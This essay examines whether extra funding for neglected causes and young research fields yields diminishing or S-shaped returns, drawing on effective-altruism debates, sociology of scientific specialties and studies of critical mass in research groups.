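Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that effective altruists use "neglectedness" in several senses. It can mean that extra resources would fund more promising work, which is what a donor wants to know. It can also mean that the donor cares about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars are going into it. He expected most people to use these last two senses because they are easier to measure. But a donor can't tell from either of them what the next dollar would do without also knowing the returns curve.

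William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that diminishing returns were "not exactly correct" and that "it's actually an S curve". His example was war between great powers, which he thought was an important problem, but he had little to suggest when people asked what they could do about it. He thought returns increase while the first people in a new cause work out where they can contribute. He took this as a reason not to spread effort too thinly, and to keep working on causes such as AI, where effective altruists had already built the infrastructure. He still wanted some people to investigate other causes.

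Saulius Šimčikas likewise called the set-up costs he described in animal welfare only a minor argument against new causes, because the knowledge gained by trying one could be worth more than those costs.

Donny Feng went further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claiming that returns are S-shaped in most real-life cases. He accepts that returns diminish when each piece of work is independent, as when a charity hands out malaria nets. He expects them to increase when work needs a large upfront investment, when people get better with practice, or when something becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

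Solar power is one of Feng's two main examples. Investment in renewable energy, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng concludes that solar is at the start of its growth phase. He thinks a donor who preferred geothermal energy because it gets less money would miss the benefits of building one technology at scale, along with the grid storage and charging stations that go with it.

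The 7% figure measures how far adoption has gone, not what another dollar would add. That depends partly on what counts as a result. Manufacturing often follows an experience curve, where the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Returns increase if the result is the number of panels installed, because each dollar buys more panels than the last, but they diminish if the result is the fall in cost, because each doubling takes twice as much output as the one before. Cotton-Barratt listed experience curves among his examples of logarithmic returns.

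Feng's other example is alternative proteins, such as plant-based and cultivated meat. Advocates have helped secure over $2 billion of public money for them, but by his account they haven't reached the tipping point. If he is right, they don't satisfy the third premise. A small donor would be giving to a cause still on the slow part of its curve, and the case for doing so depends on many other people providing the rest of the money needed to reach the tipping point. Feng says he isn't arguing that well-funded areas are better than neglected ones, only that neglectedness doesn't always track marginal impact. His examples support that claim, but they don't show that a donation does more good in a better-funded cause.

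### Two causes on one curve

Suppose the neglected cause has used 10 researcher-years and the busier one 80, and both follow the same Hill curve. An extra researcher-year adds 0.03 percentage points to the neglected cause and 0.84 to the busier one, about 28 times as much. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra researcher-year should add one eighth as much to the busier cause as to the neglected one, because the busier cause has already used eight times as many. The two models' estimates of the busier cause's relative return therefore differ by a factor of more than 200.

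This comparison is for a single researcher-year. The table shows the average gain per researcher-year, in percentage points, for donors who can fund more than one.

| Researcher-years added | Neglected cause | Busier cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 89 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 116 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

A donor with 116 researcher-years to give should choose the neglected cause, if the choice is all or nothing. That much effort carries it through the slow start and the whole of the steep part. The busier cause has already had a good deal of its steep part, so much of the same gift would arrive after returns had flattened out. (Splitting the gift, with 93 for the neglected cause and 23 for the busier one, would do slightly better than either.)

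Donors break even at about 89 researcher-years, which is more than the busier cause has received so far. Few individuals can give on that scale, but a large foundation might. Two donors who agree on every fact about the causes can therefore be right to give to different ones, because they have different amounts to give.

The size of the gap between the two causes also matters. On this curve, a small donor does more good in the busier cause only if that cause's total effort is between 10 and about 310 researcher-years. Above that, so little remains to be done that the donor again does more good in the neglected cause. The gap in spending between global health and factory farming is far wider than this range allows, so if those two problems had the same curve, the S-shape would give no reason to prefer global health.

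The two causes almost certainly have different curves. If *K* were only 10 for the neglected cause in the example, another researcher-year there would add 7.5 percentage points, about nine times as much as in the busier cause.

### Are increasing returns confined to tiny causes?

80,000 Hours rejects the first premise for most purposes. It sees good theoretical and empirical arguments that diminishing returns are the norm. It allows that very small scales may be an exception, but otherwise expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problem areas.

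An organisation may have increasing returns even if the area it works in does not. A charity with two employees needs accounts, a website and a legal registration, so its tenth employee may well add more than its second. But a cause may contain thirty charities that are all past this stage, and a new donor can then give to whichever has the best use for the money.

A young research field may have only one or two groups, so an organisation's curve is nearly the same as the field's. Some costs are also shared across the field. Once one group has built an instrument and published the design, others can copy it. Unlike accounting, which every charity has to do for itself, this kind of work only has to be done once per field.

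Even a very small phase of increasing returns can last for years. In its scoring table, 80,000 Hours treats a problem with ten full-time staff as roughly equivalent to one with $1 million of annual spending. A field of ten researchers on the example curve would take about eight years to reach its inflection point. Funders could easily give up after eight years of disappointing results, even though the total amount at stake would be tiny compared with global health spending.

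80,000 Hours's position is more persuasive against the third premise, because a cause with sensible funders shouldn't stay on the steep part of its curve for long. If the last dollar did enough good to be worth giving, and the next will do more, funders have no reason to stop. Economists reason the same way about a firm with increasing returns, which can expand and undercut its competitors until its returns stop increasing.

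Donors respond to results much less reliably than customers respond to prices. Some causes may remain on the steep part of the curve because nobody has noticed, or because the people who have noticed don't have enough money. A field that has just doubled in size may also be passing through it. But if a cause has had a large, steady budget for decades, its returns are more likely to have fallen already, and a donor relying on the third premise should be able to explain why they haven't.

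### Does solvability already include the effect?

The three-factor framework can handle an S-curve if someone scores it correctly. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as how much of a problem would be solved by doubling the resources going into it. In the example, doubling effort solves about 0.7% of the problem for the neglected cause (from 10 to 20) and about 47% for the busier one (from 80 to 160).

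With two points for every tenfold difference, the busier cause scores almost four points higher on solvability, and the neglected cause scores almost two points higher on neglectedness. The busier cause is therefore ahead by nearly two points, or about eight times the good per researcher-year. The factor is eight instead of 28 because doubling adds 10 researcher-years to the neglected cause and 80 to the busier one, and these aren't marginal changes.

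The framework gives the wrong answer if the scorer assumes the two causes are equally solvable. Neglectedness then decides the comparison, and the neglected cause appears eight times better when it is much worse for a small donor. Šimčikas accepted that the formal definitions already cover set-up costs and said he was writing for people who use the framework casually. He also noted that the framework cannot be applied to a cause with no resources, because zero cannot be increased by a percentage.

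Someone still has to estimate what doubling a young field's resources would do. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predicting the future. When a problem needs new techniques, the score is usually a judgement call. People who suspect an S-curve will judge differently from those who don't, so they can use identical definitions and still disagree about where the money should go.

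The method is also too coarse to settle such a disagreement. The two-point gap in this example is less than the four points 80,000 Hours looks for, even though an eightfold difference matters a great deal to a donor.

### Other people's future work

All four premises are about the present, but other people will probably keep working on both causes. If results depend only on the total effort a cause eventually receives, a donor should consider where on the curve each cause will end up.

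Suppose other people will take the neglected cause from 10 researcher-years to 100 over the next decade, and the busier one from 80 to 300. One extra researcher-year now would bring the neglected cause's total to 101 and add about 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.03 in the busier cause. The neglected cause is therefore more than twenty times better, even for a small donor, and even though the extra work would have almost no visible results this year. If everyone else is about to abandon the neglected cause, the original comparison still holds.

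80,000 Hours says it has no general method for accounting for future effort. It suggests considering where resources are heading and avoiding extreme neglectedness scores. That makes sense if growth brings diminishing returns, but on an S-curve the expected growth of a neglected cause can be the main reason to join it.

A donor may also influence whether others join. Feng points out that giving to a little-known cause can draw attention to it, while one more gift to a well-funded cause is less likely to change anyone's behaviour. In the example, ten researcher-years directly add about 0.7 percentage points in the neglected cause, compared with 8.3 in the busier one. But if others then brought the neglected cause from 20 to 126 researcher-years, they would add another 66 points. To make up the difference, the early gift would only have to raise the chance of that growth by about 12 percentage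 points.

This calculation overstates the early donor's impact because it leaves out the value of what the newcomers would otherwise have done. If they would have put the same 106 researcher-years into the busier cause, they would have produced about 53 points there, so the net gain from attracting them is about 13 points rather than 66. The gain would be larger if they came from less useful work, as many advocates of a new cause presumably expect.

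### When early work is worth most

Different kinds of early work also have very different effects on what comes later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. He called one disadvantage of early work "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may later find that it was the wrong one, or that mainstream researchers would have dealt with it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

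However, he thought some early work could be worth ten times as much as later work. This includes finding out that a movement is going in the wrong direction, and recruiting people who will do most of the work themselves. He suggested that an hour of early movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later labour. These were rough guesses, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. The case for putting off specific research is weaker if the risk is closer.

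Ord accepted that a movement may need some specific research early, because people won't join or fund something that stays abstract for too long. Such research might also show whether a risk is credible. But he thought the main reason to do it early in these cases was its effect on later work.

Ord was least sure about what he called serial depth, where each stage has to be finished before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. The five researchers with no vocabulary and no instrument had this problem. A hundred researchers who arrived later couldn't necessarily have done the same five years of work in three months, because nobody can design an instrument before deciding what it should measure. If a field will be needed by a certain date, its slow stages may have to start long before then. But Ord noted that the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of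 years at most.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things equal, people should prefer to work early, and on risks that might arrive early. He gave three reasons: nobody knows when the risks will come, more people will probably work on them later, and extra work has diminishing returns. If the last two hold, an hour of work is worth more now, while few people are working on the risks, than it will be later.

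On the early, slow part of an S-curve, the argument for neglected causes from diminishing returns does not apply. If a small amount of work achieves little on its own, a donor may do better to save the money and spend it once others are ready to contribute. Delaying would be a mistake if the work has to happen in a fixed order, or if the others are waiting for someone to start.

Uncertainty about dates still favours early work, but it doesn't necessarily favour a neglected cause. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI arrives soon, since there would be no time to prepare for those later. But an early deadline leaves less time for other people to get a neglected cause past its slow start. If a cause has had 10 researcher-years of work and will get only another 10 before the deadline, a small donor who adds one more will achieve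 very little. A donor who can pay for a hundred might still get it past the slow start in time, if enough of the work can be done in parallel.

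## How a research specialty forms, stage by stage

A field gets past its slow start when its early researchers build things that later ones can use. Sociologists of science have studied how this happens in specialties, which are communities of researchers who share questions, methods and channels of communication. Most divide the process into stages. A stage produces increasing returns only if it lets each later researcher get more done, rather than just bringing in more researchers.

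### Mullins and the phage group

The American sociologist Nicholas Mullins based his model on the phage group, a loose set of biologists and physicists who studied bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) to learn how genes carry information. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), he distinguished four stages by who was in contact with whom. The first three columns below follow Harvey's summary in *Social Research Glossary* (2012). The last column is an inference, because Mullins studied ties between scientists, not how much each one achieved.

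| Stage | Who is in contact | What they build | Effect on later researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two or more scientists with a similar outlook, who may not know each other | A shared problem | Little, as nobody coordinates |
| Network | Pairs and threes who talk, write papers together and recruit one another | A first success and an agreed style of work | Perhaps more productive, if they can compare results |
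| Cluster | Typically three or more PhDs with their students, in one or a few places | A training route and a group identity | More numerous, and perhaps quicker to learn |
| Specialty | Former students at many institutions | Regular recruitment and jobs | Mainly more numerous |

The phage group began in 1933–34, when Max Delbrück, Leo Szilard and some other physicists decided that the future of their part of physics lay in biology. But for the next decade, people working on phages had little systematic contact. Delbrück and his main collaborator, Salvador Luria, were at different American universities, and the war cut off many of the others. Recruitment picked up after the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?* in 1944.

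In 1946 Delbrück, Luria and Alfred Hershey started recruiting systematically, mainly through a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory in New York State. (The foreword to a book by Mark Adams, who taught the course for years, dates the course to 1945.) Mullins thought Delbrück's great advantage over similar scientists was seeing that ordinary university training wouldn't give him enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum of the early discoveries.

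The course brought in more people and probably made each of them more productive, since they didn't have to work out the methods alone. More than 40% of the group were physicists. Few members stayed long, and even most of the earliest ones moved on. This suggests that the group's progress accumulated in its methods and experimental standards rather than in a lasting team.

Mullins described what clusters usually look like, and the groups in this model are very small. That doesn't establish that three PhDs are a critical mass, because he didn't show that a group with two would have failed.

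### Crane's invisible colleges

In her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, Diana Crane tried to explain why a specialty's growth speeds up and then slows. An invisible college is an informal network of researchers at different institutions who exchange unpublished work and visit one another. The historian Derek Price had put its maximum size at about a hundred, the most people he thought anyone could keep up with personally. Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. According to Harvey, she concluded that a few very productive scientists recruited and influenced many of the others.

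In Crane's account, a new idea spreads through personal contact, so a specialty's growth follows a logistic curve. Growth is slow while there are few members to pass the idea on, accelerates as recruits bring in more recruits, and slows again when few potential recruits are left or the central problem has lost its interest. She expected linear growth where researchers have little contact with each other.

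In this invented example, 1,000 people might join a field. In the first version, each member recruits one person every two years at first, then fewer as fewer people are left to recruit. In the second, five people a year find the field by reading about it.

| Year | Members, with personal recruitment | Members, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 73 | 35 |
| 10 | 411 | 60 |
| 15 | 919 | 85 |

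If every member writes one paper a year, the number of papers follows the same S-curve, even though returns to effort are constant.

This example has no threshold either. A field that started with one member instead of ten would follow the same path about six years later. A field needs a critical mass to sustain itself only if groups below that size shrink. That might happen if students left because there were too few colleagues to hire them.

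Crane thought that communication helps people do better work. A core of journals and leading scientists repeats important ideas often enough to reach everyone who needs them, and contact with other fields brings in new ones. But she also saw that a journal could hold a field back. A closed "school" that starts its own journal can avoid criticism from outside referees, and may then publish a great deal without learning much.

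Some of the best evidence on productivity is against increasing returns. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, tracked the variables sociologists used in one problem area over 25 years. About a third of the innovations came when only 5% of the area's eventual authors had published in it. These early authors therefore produced at least nine times as many innovations per person as later arrivals.

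This isn't conclusive, because it is easiest to introduce something new when nothing is there yet. The five researchers with no agreed vocabulary would also have scored well on new terms, though they had answered none of their questions. Also, an author who spends ten years on a problem may put in far more effort than one who writes a single paper.

The growth curves are weak evidence. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, quotes a review by the sociologist Hagstrom, who thought straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. Hagstrom also suggested that the poorly connected areas might be very young or very old. If so, their lack of contact may not be what slowed their growth.

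Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Crane called her model "highly speculative". It described change over time, but each study behind it covered a single moment. She still thought later research had mostly supported it.

### Radio astronomy after the war

Radio astronomy began with a discovery that hardly anyone followed up for years, whereas the phage group had a plan before it had many members. In 1933 Karl Jansky of Bell Telephone Laboratories detected radio waves from the galaxy. Grote Reber confirmed the finding and later mapped the sky with a home-made telescope. According to Cavendish Astrophysics' *A Brief History of Radio Astronomy in Cambridge*, professional astronomers took little notice.

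Edge and Mulkay's *Astronomy Transformed* (1976) studies how radio astronomy emerged in Britain. Its people came mostly from outside astronomy. In 1939 Martin Ryle joined a Cambridge group studying the upper atmosphere, and he spent the war at the government's radar research establishment. Longair's *Tuning in to the cosmos* traces Cambridge radio astronomy to this wartime work. Sullivan's *Cosmic Noise* recounts how, in the decade after the war, Ryle, Bernard Lovell and others discovered a sky quite different from the one optical astronomers knew.

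In radio astronomy, the early stages produced equipment and the skill to use it, which can raise productivity directly. A better receiver, for example, lets the next observer detect fainter sources. Astronomers didn't have to pay for much of this work, because the armed forces needed radar for their own reasons. A plot of the field's results against astronomers' spending would therefore omit part of the fixed cost and make the slow start look shorter and cheaper than it was.

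### Movements and their resources

Mullins and Crane say little about money or status. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, put them at the centre. They treat a new specialty or school of thought as a kind of social movement, in which people organise to promote a programme that others in their field resist. They make four claims:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
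2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to jobs, funding, prestige, and scarce equipment or data.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has places, such as particular departments or conferences, where members can spend time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of the people they want to persuade.

These conditions describe how a movement gets a cause, a livelihood, recruits and an audience. Success means prestige and a stable place in academic institutions. Jobs and equipment may also help researchers get more done, but the theory doesn't depend on that. A movement could gain professorships and students even if each new member contributed less than the one before.

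In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel said that a movement needs new ideas to succeed, but that they don't explain its success. In his view, ideas succeed because their supporters build networks and alliances. He pointed to climate change denial, whose supporters organised before climate scientists did and blocked policy very effectively. This example shows that an organised movement can succeed without adding to knowledge.

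### Shneider's four stages

Alexander Shneider, the founder of a vaccine company, gives the account closest to an S-shaped returns curve. The blog post *Four Stages of Science* (2009) discusses his paper. In Shneider's first stage, scientists introduce new things to study and a language for describing them. In the second, they develop a toolbox of methods. In the third, they apply those methods to the things they set out to study, producing most of the specific knowledge and the largest number of original papers. In the fourth, they preserve the knowledge, teach it and put it to use, but make no more groundbreaking discoveries.

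The first two stages build what the third needs, so each researcher may achieve more once the tools exist. A rise in the number of papers wouldn't be enough to show this, because the third stage might simply have more people in it. Shneider thought that each stage suits a different type of scientist, and that knowing the stages could help researchers plan their careers. If he is right, a funder who looks only for people with long publication records may miss the scientists a first-stage field needs. But he based his classification on his experience of science and didn't measure returns in fields as they moved through the stages.

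### Ideas, leaders, instruments or jobs

All these writers think a specialty needs more than a good idea. Mullins, Crane, and Frickel and Gross also agree that recruitment depends on personal contact, but they disagree about what comes first.

In Mullins's account, a specialty starts with a shared outlook on a problem. The group then needs a research programme, a place to train students, and a leader who can organise the work, and regular jobs come last. Crane starts with an innovation, which a few leaders spread. Frickel and Gross start with discontented scientists who already have high status, and treat jobs as a condition of success. Shneider puts language before tools. In radio astronomy, many of the tools and skills came from a different line of work.

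The order of the stages matters to a donor. If jobs can create a specialty, a donor could start one by paying for ten research posts. But if a specialty needs a shared problem first, the people hired may drift back to their earlier work.

One can tell the story of the phage group in terms of its ideas, its leader, its institutional support or its tools. Physicists were debating whether physics could fully explain heredity, and Delbrück recruited energetically. Cold Spring Harbor provided postdoctoral positions and flexible short-term money. The group also had new instruments and materials. Creager (2009), in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, follows the radioactive isotopes that became essential to biology after the war, and notes that histories of this kind give a different picture of the field's turning points from histories of ideas and institutions. Because the group had all these ingredients,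 its success can't show which of them it could have done without.

### Reading the stages backwards

The main objection to stage models is that they mostly come from fields that succeeded, and that people worked out the stages afterwards. Harvey makes this objection to Mullins's work. The phage group got its name and its boundaries only in retrospect, once molecular biology had become important. Mullins believed that most groups fail. Testing whether a leader, a programme and a summer course help a group succeed would require knowing how many of the failed groups had them too.

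This objection applies less to Frickel and Gross, because they used negative cases as well as positive ones. But they offered their four claims as a starting point, not as the result of a systematic comparison. The fourth is also hard to test. If the only sign that an idea fits people's concerns is that they adopted it, the claim can't be wrong. Frickel acknowledged in 2014 that case studies aren't designed to produce general knowledge, and called for comparisons across disciplines and countries.

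He also wondered whether new fields arrive in waves. Social psychology and criminology appeared in the 1930s, for example, and universities created degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. He said these examples were far from complete. If the pattern is real, a field's chances may depend as much on the decade in which it starts as on what its members have built.

It is hard to say which stage a field has reached even with hindsight, and a donor at the time would have even less evidence. Lauren Urban, writing about Shneider's theory in *The Scientist*, gives James Watson and Francis Crick as examples of first-stage scientists, but they proposed the structure of DNA in 1953, almost twenty years after Delbrück and Szilard had made their plan. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, noted that people generally date the start of molecular biology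 to a paper of 1944.

Early growth is a poor guide to how large a specialty will become. Small (2005) pointed out that Crane's logistic curve in effect forecasts how much a research area will grow, but earlier attempts to predict growth had produced no definitive answer. In the recruitment example, the field has 73 members after five years if 1,000 people might join, and 76 if 10,000 might. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart, yet after fifteen years the field has about 900 members in the first case and more than 3,300 in the second.

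The evidence is harder to use because few sociologists have been present early enough to record what a specialty's first members could and couldn't do. Chubin quotes David Edge's remark that by the time sociologists study a specialty, "it may have done its best work".

Funders can use a stage model as a list of things a young field may lack, even if fields don't all go through the same stages in the same order. Delbrück had a problem and a method but too few students, and a summer course brought in more. Radio astronomy in the 1930s already had a striking discovery, so a few people who could build receivers would probably have helped it more than another paper announcing the discovery.

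A stage model can also help researchers decide where to look for increasing returns. If the phage course made people more productive, those who took it should have got results sooner than equally able scientists who learned the methods on their own. The number of graduates would only measure how popular the course was.

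## Whether critical mass can be measured

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure critical mass, but they haven't all measured the same thing. For whole fields, it has meant the number of authors at which most of them belong to one connected network. For research groups in British universities, it has meant half the size at which quality stops rising quickly. Neither is a size below which research yields nothing. Other studies test only whether output grows faster or more slowly than resources, without estimating a critical mass.

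### When a field becomes one network

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, traced nine fields through their co-authorship networks, which link authors who have written a paper together. A new field's network consists of small, separate clusters. At some point most of the clusters join up, and a chain of co-authors then connects nearly everyone.

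This happens because the networks get denser as they grow. If *N* is the number of authors, the number of links follows

links = constant × *N*^*α*

where *α* is called the densification exponent. If *α* is 1, the average author has the same number of co-authors however large the field gets. In quantum computing *α* is 1.22, so doubling the number of authors multiplies the links by about 2.3 and gives the average author about 16% more co-authors.

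In a network whose links form at random, a giant cluster appears once people have more than one link each on average. The nine fields needed between 1.65 and about 4 links per person, presumably because many of their links were redundant. For example, three people who write a paper together have two links each, but the paper doesn't connect them to anyone else.

| Field | Densification exponent | Authors when the network joined up | Authors by the end of the record |
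|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 1.05 | 18 | 66,629 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.12 | 61 | 14,620 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 3,410 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4,190 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 7,518 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 2,292 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 25,022 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 36,984 |

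The largest of these critical sizes is about 350 times the smallest. By the time sustainability science had formed a connected network of authors, it had more authors than cosmic inflation, cosmic strings or carbon nanotubes had in their entire records. Nobody could use these figures to predict how many people a new field will need.

Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret the transition as a sign that a field has acquired shared questions, concepts and methods, and suggest that policymakers could watch for it. They and a third author had already reported it in seven of eight fields, all except cold fusion, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009).

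However, the transition measures how connected a field's authors are, not their results per unit of effort. Imagine a field of 100 authors in ten teams of ten, where everyone has written with all of their teammates and nobody else. The largest cluster contains 10% of the field. Nine joint papers, each linking one team to the next, would raise that to 100%, while the number of links would go from 450 to 459. The field's structure would change completely, but its output would have grown by only nine papers. Real fields looked much like this near the transition, with tight groups joined by a few loose ties.

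Densification also depends partly on how many authors each paper has. A paper by two new authors adds one link to the network, and a paper by ten adds 45. If teams get larger as a field grows, the field's exponent will rise above 1 even if separate teams have no more contact than before.

The choice of data can also create the appearance of a transition. In *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, Barabási, Jeong and colleagues saw a giant cluster grow in mathematics and neuroscience between 1991 and 1998, but attributed this to their database starting in 1991, which left out earlier collaborations. They believed that in most fields nearly everyone who collaborates belongs to a single cluster from very early on. Bettencourt and Kaiser's records start close to the beginning of each field, so this problem is smaller. But their networks include only papers on the topic,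 so two cosmologists who had worked together for years would appear unconnected until they wrote a paper together on inflation.

### Papers per author

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper from the same team, comes closer to measuring returns. For six fields, the team compared the number of papers published each year with the number of authors new to the field that year. They fitted another power law, in which an exponent above 1 means that the number of papers grows faster than the number of new authors.

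| Field | Exponent | If the number of new authors doubles, papers multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, above about 1,000 new authors a year | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.5 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.2 |
| Quantum computing, below that level | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | 1.7 |

Of the nine fields, bird flu and prions joined into one network at the smallest sizes, but in these two fields papers per new author fell as recruitment grew. Joining up therefore didn't guarantee rising output per author. In quantum computing, joining up and rising output per author didn't happen together, as the network joined up with 171 authors, well before the field was recruiting 1,000 a year.

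Quantum computing is the most suggestive case for an S-curve, because its returns were constant until about 1994–95 and increasing afterwards. But the change came when new algorithms and experiments had shown that quantum computers could do something useful, and recruitment took off in the same period. We cannot tell from this record whether the field became more productive because it was larger, or grew because of a discovery. Bettencourt and colleagues thought that heavy funding and media attention might explain the high exponents in both quantum computing and nanotubes.

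Counting only new authors is also misleading. Suppose a field recruits 100 people every year, and each writes one paper a year from then on. The field publishes 100 papers in its first year and 1,000 in its tenth. Papers per new author have risen tenfold, although nobody has become more productive.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, avoided this problem by counting all the authors in each of several hundred subfields of physics and mathematics, and 129 of economics. The number of papers rose with the number of authors, with exponents of 1.036 for physics, 1.074 for mathematics and 1.010 for economics. Even in mathematics, a subfield with ten times as many authors has only about 19% more papers per author.

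That small advantage disappears when someone who has written three papers counts three times instead of once. The exponents then fall to 0.877, 0.962 and 0.947, which means papers in larger subfields have more authors. If each appearance on a paper takes about the same work, returns are diminishing slightly. Citations per author rose with size, with exponents of 1.09 to 1.16, but a larger subfield also has more people to cite its papers.

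Papers and citations are crude measures of progress. The square-root relation that Cotton-Barratt cited for new fields comes from Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), which used data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. If the relation correctly describes the early phases of those disciplines, their returns diminished from the beginning, with no slow start.

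Wagner-Döbler also found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. The same discipline can therefore have increasing or diminishing returns, depending on what counts as a result.

### Research groups in Britain

The most explicit attempt to calculate a critical mass is about groups. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, assumed that a group's strength comes partly from its members as individuals and partly from the pairs who work together. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

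*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2

where *a* is the average strength of an individual and *b* the average contribution of a pair. Five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. Dividing by *N* gives strength per head, which Kenna and Berche call quality, and it rises in a straight line as the group grows. The rise can't continue forever, because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues. Beyond some breakpoint the group splits into subgroups, and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

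Kenna and Berche tested this against Britain's Research Assessment Exercise of 2008, in which panels of experts graded the work that universities submitted in each subject. A "group" means everyone a university entered in a subject, usually permanent staff. Applied mathematics had 45 groups of 1 to 80 members, and the line bent at 12.5 members. They put the critical mass at half of that, 6.2. The critical mass was 12.7 for physics, 10.4 for biology and 20.4 for medical sciences. Pure mathematics had no visible bend, so they concluded that its critical mass is two or less. Computer science had three possible bends, which they took as a sign that it is several disciplines.

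The critical mass is half the breakpoint because it is defined by where a new researcher would add most to the discipline's total strength. The table uses rounded figures close to those for applied mathematics. Quality starts at 5, rises by 2.5 for each member up to the twelfth, and stays at 35 after that.

| Members before the hire | Total strength before | Total strength after | Added by the new member |
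|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 120 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 120 | 157.5 | 37.5 |
| 11 | 357.5 | 420 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 700 | 735 | 35 |

A new member adds 35 to any large group. In smaller groups, the gain passes 35 at about six members, half the breakpoint of twelve. Nothing else changes at six, since marginal returns are already rising before that size and keep rising until the breakpoint, which is the curve's inflection point.

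The rule also assumes that quality stays constant beyond the breakpoint. In applied mathematics, quality kept rising by about 0.4 points for each added member, compared with 2.5 below the breakpoint. By those estimates, a group of more than about 45 people would gain more from a new member than any group below the breakpoint.

Kenna and Berche describe groups below the critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but they used a single assessment and didn't follow any groups over time. The nearest they have to evidence is that no chemistry group had fewer than ten members, from which they inferred that most smaller groups had already died out. Their later work is more cautious. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) wrote that there is clearly no threshold below which high-quality research is impossible, and called the transition at the critical mass "barely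 noticeable".

Even the breakpoint may not be real, because a smooth curve fits the data almost as well. In *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), Kenna and Berche fitted several other curves to the same data. For applied mathematics, the model with a breakpoint explained 74.2% of the variation in quality, and a smooth logarithmic curve explained 72.8%. If the logarithmic curve is right, each new member adds more to the group's total than the one before, however large the group, so marginal returns have no peak. Kenna and Berche preferred their own model because it is based on an account of how people work together, and they said they knew of no way to derive a critical mass from the others.

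### Do large groups become good, or good groups become large?

A successful group can attract money and staff, so a group's quality might explain its size. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main cause of the link between the two. If it were, they argue, size and quality would rise together until groups reached the highest possible score. The line relating quality to size bends far below that score.

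This isn't a strong argument. The line would also bend if universities stopped expanding excellent departments because they had enough teachers or had run out of money. Wealth and reputation could make a department both large and good. In statistics and operational research, Oxford entered 24.5 staff and scored 63 out of 100, Plymouth and London Metropolitan entered four each and scored 19, and Greenwich entered only two and scored 23. These universities differ in many ways besides the number of statisticians they employ.

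Kenna and Berche also had no data on who worked with whom. Larger groups might do better because their members share equipment or each have less teaching and administration, and the scores would look the same as if collaboration were the cause.

The best test would use groups that grew for reasons unrelated to their quality. One entry in statistics comes slightly closer to this, because Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt submitted their staff jointly. With 30 people it was the largest group in the subject, but it scored 31, below the average of 36.5. Kenna and Berche left it out of their main analysis because they thought it probably wasn't one cohesive group. That is reasonable, and the low score suggests that submitting more people together does not by itself raise quality. But this is only one case, and nobody knows how the two departments would have scored separately.

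### Universities and countries

Many economists have studied whether larger research organisations are more productive. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 60 studies that covered biomedical research at least in part. Of these, 51 dealt with scale:

| Whose output | Increasing returns | Constant | Diminishing | Rising, then falling | Unclear | Mixed |
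|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Departments | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Universities and institutes | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
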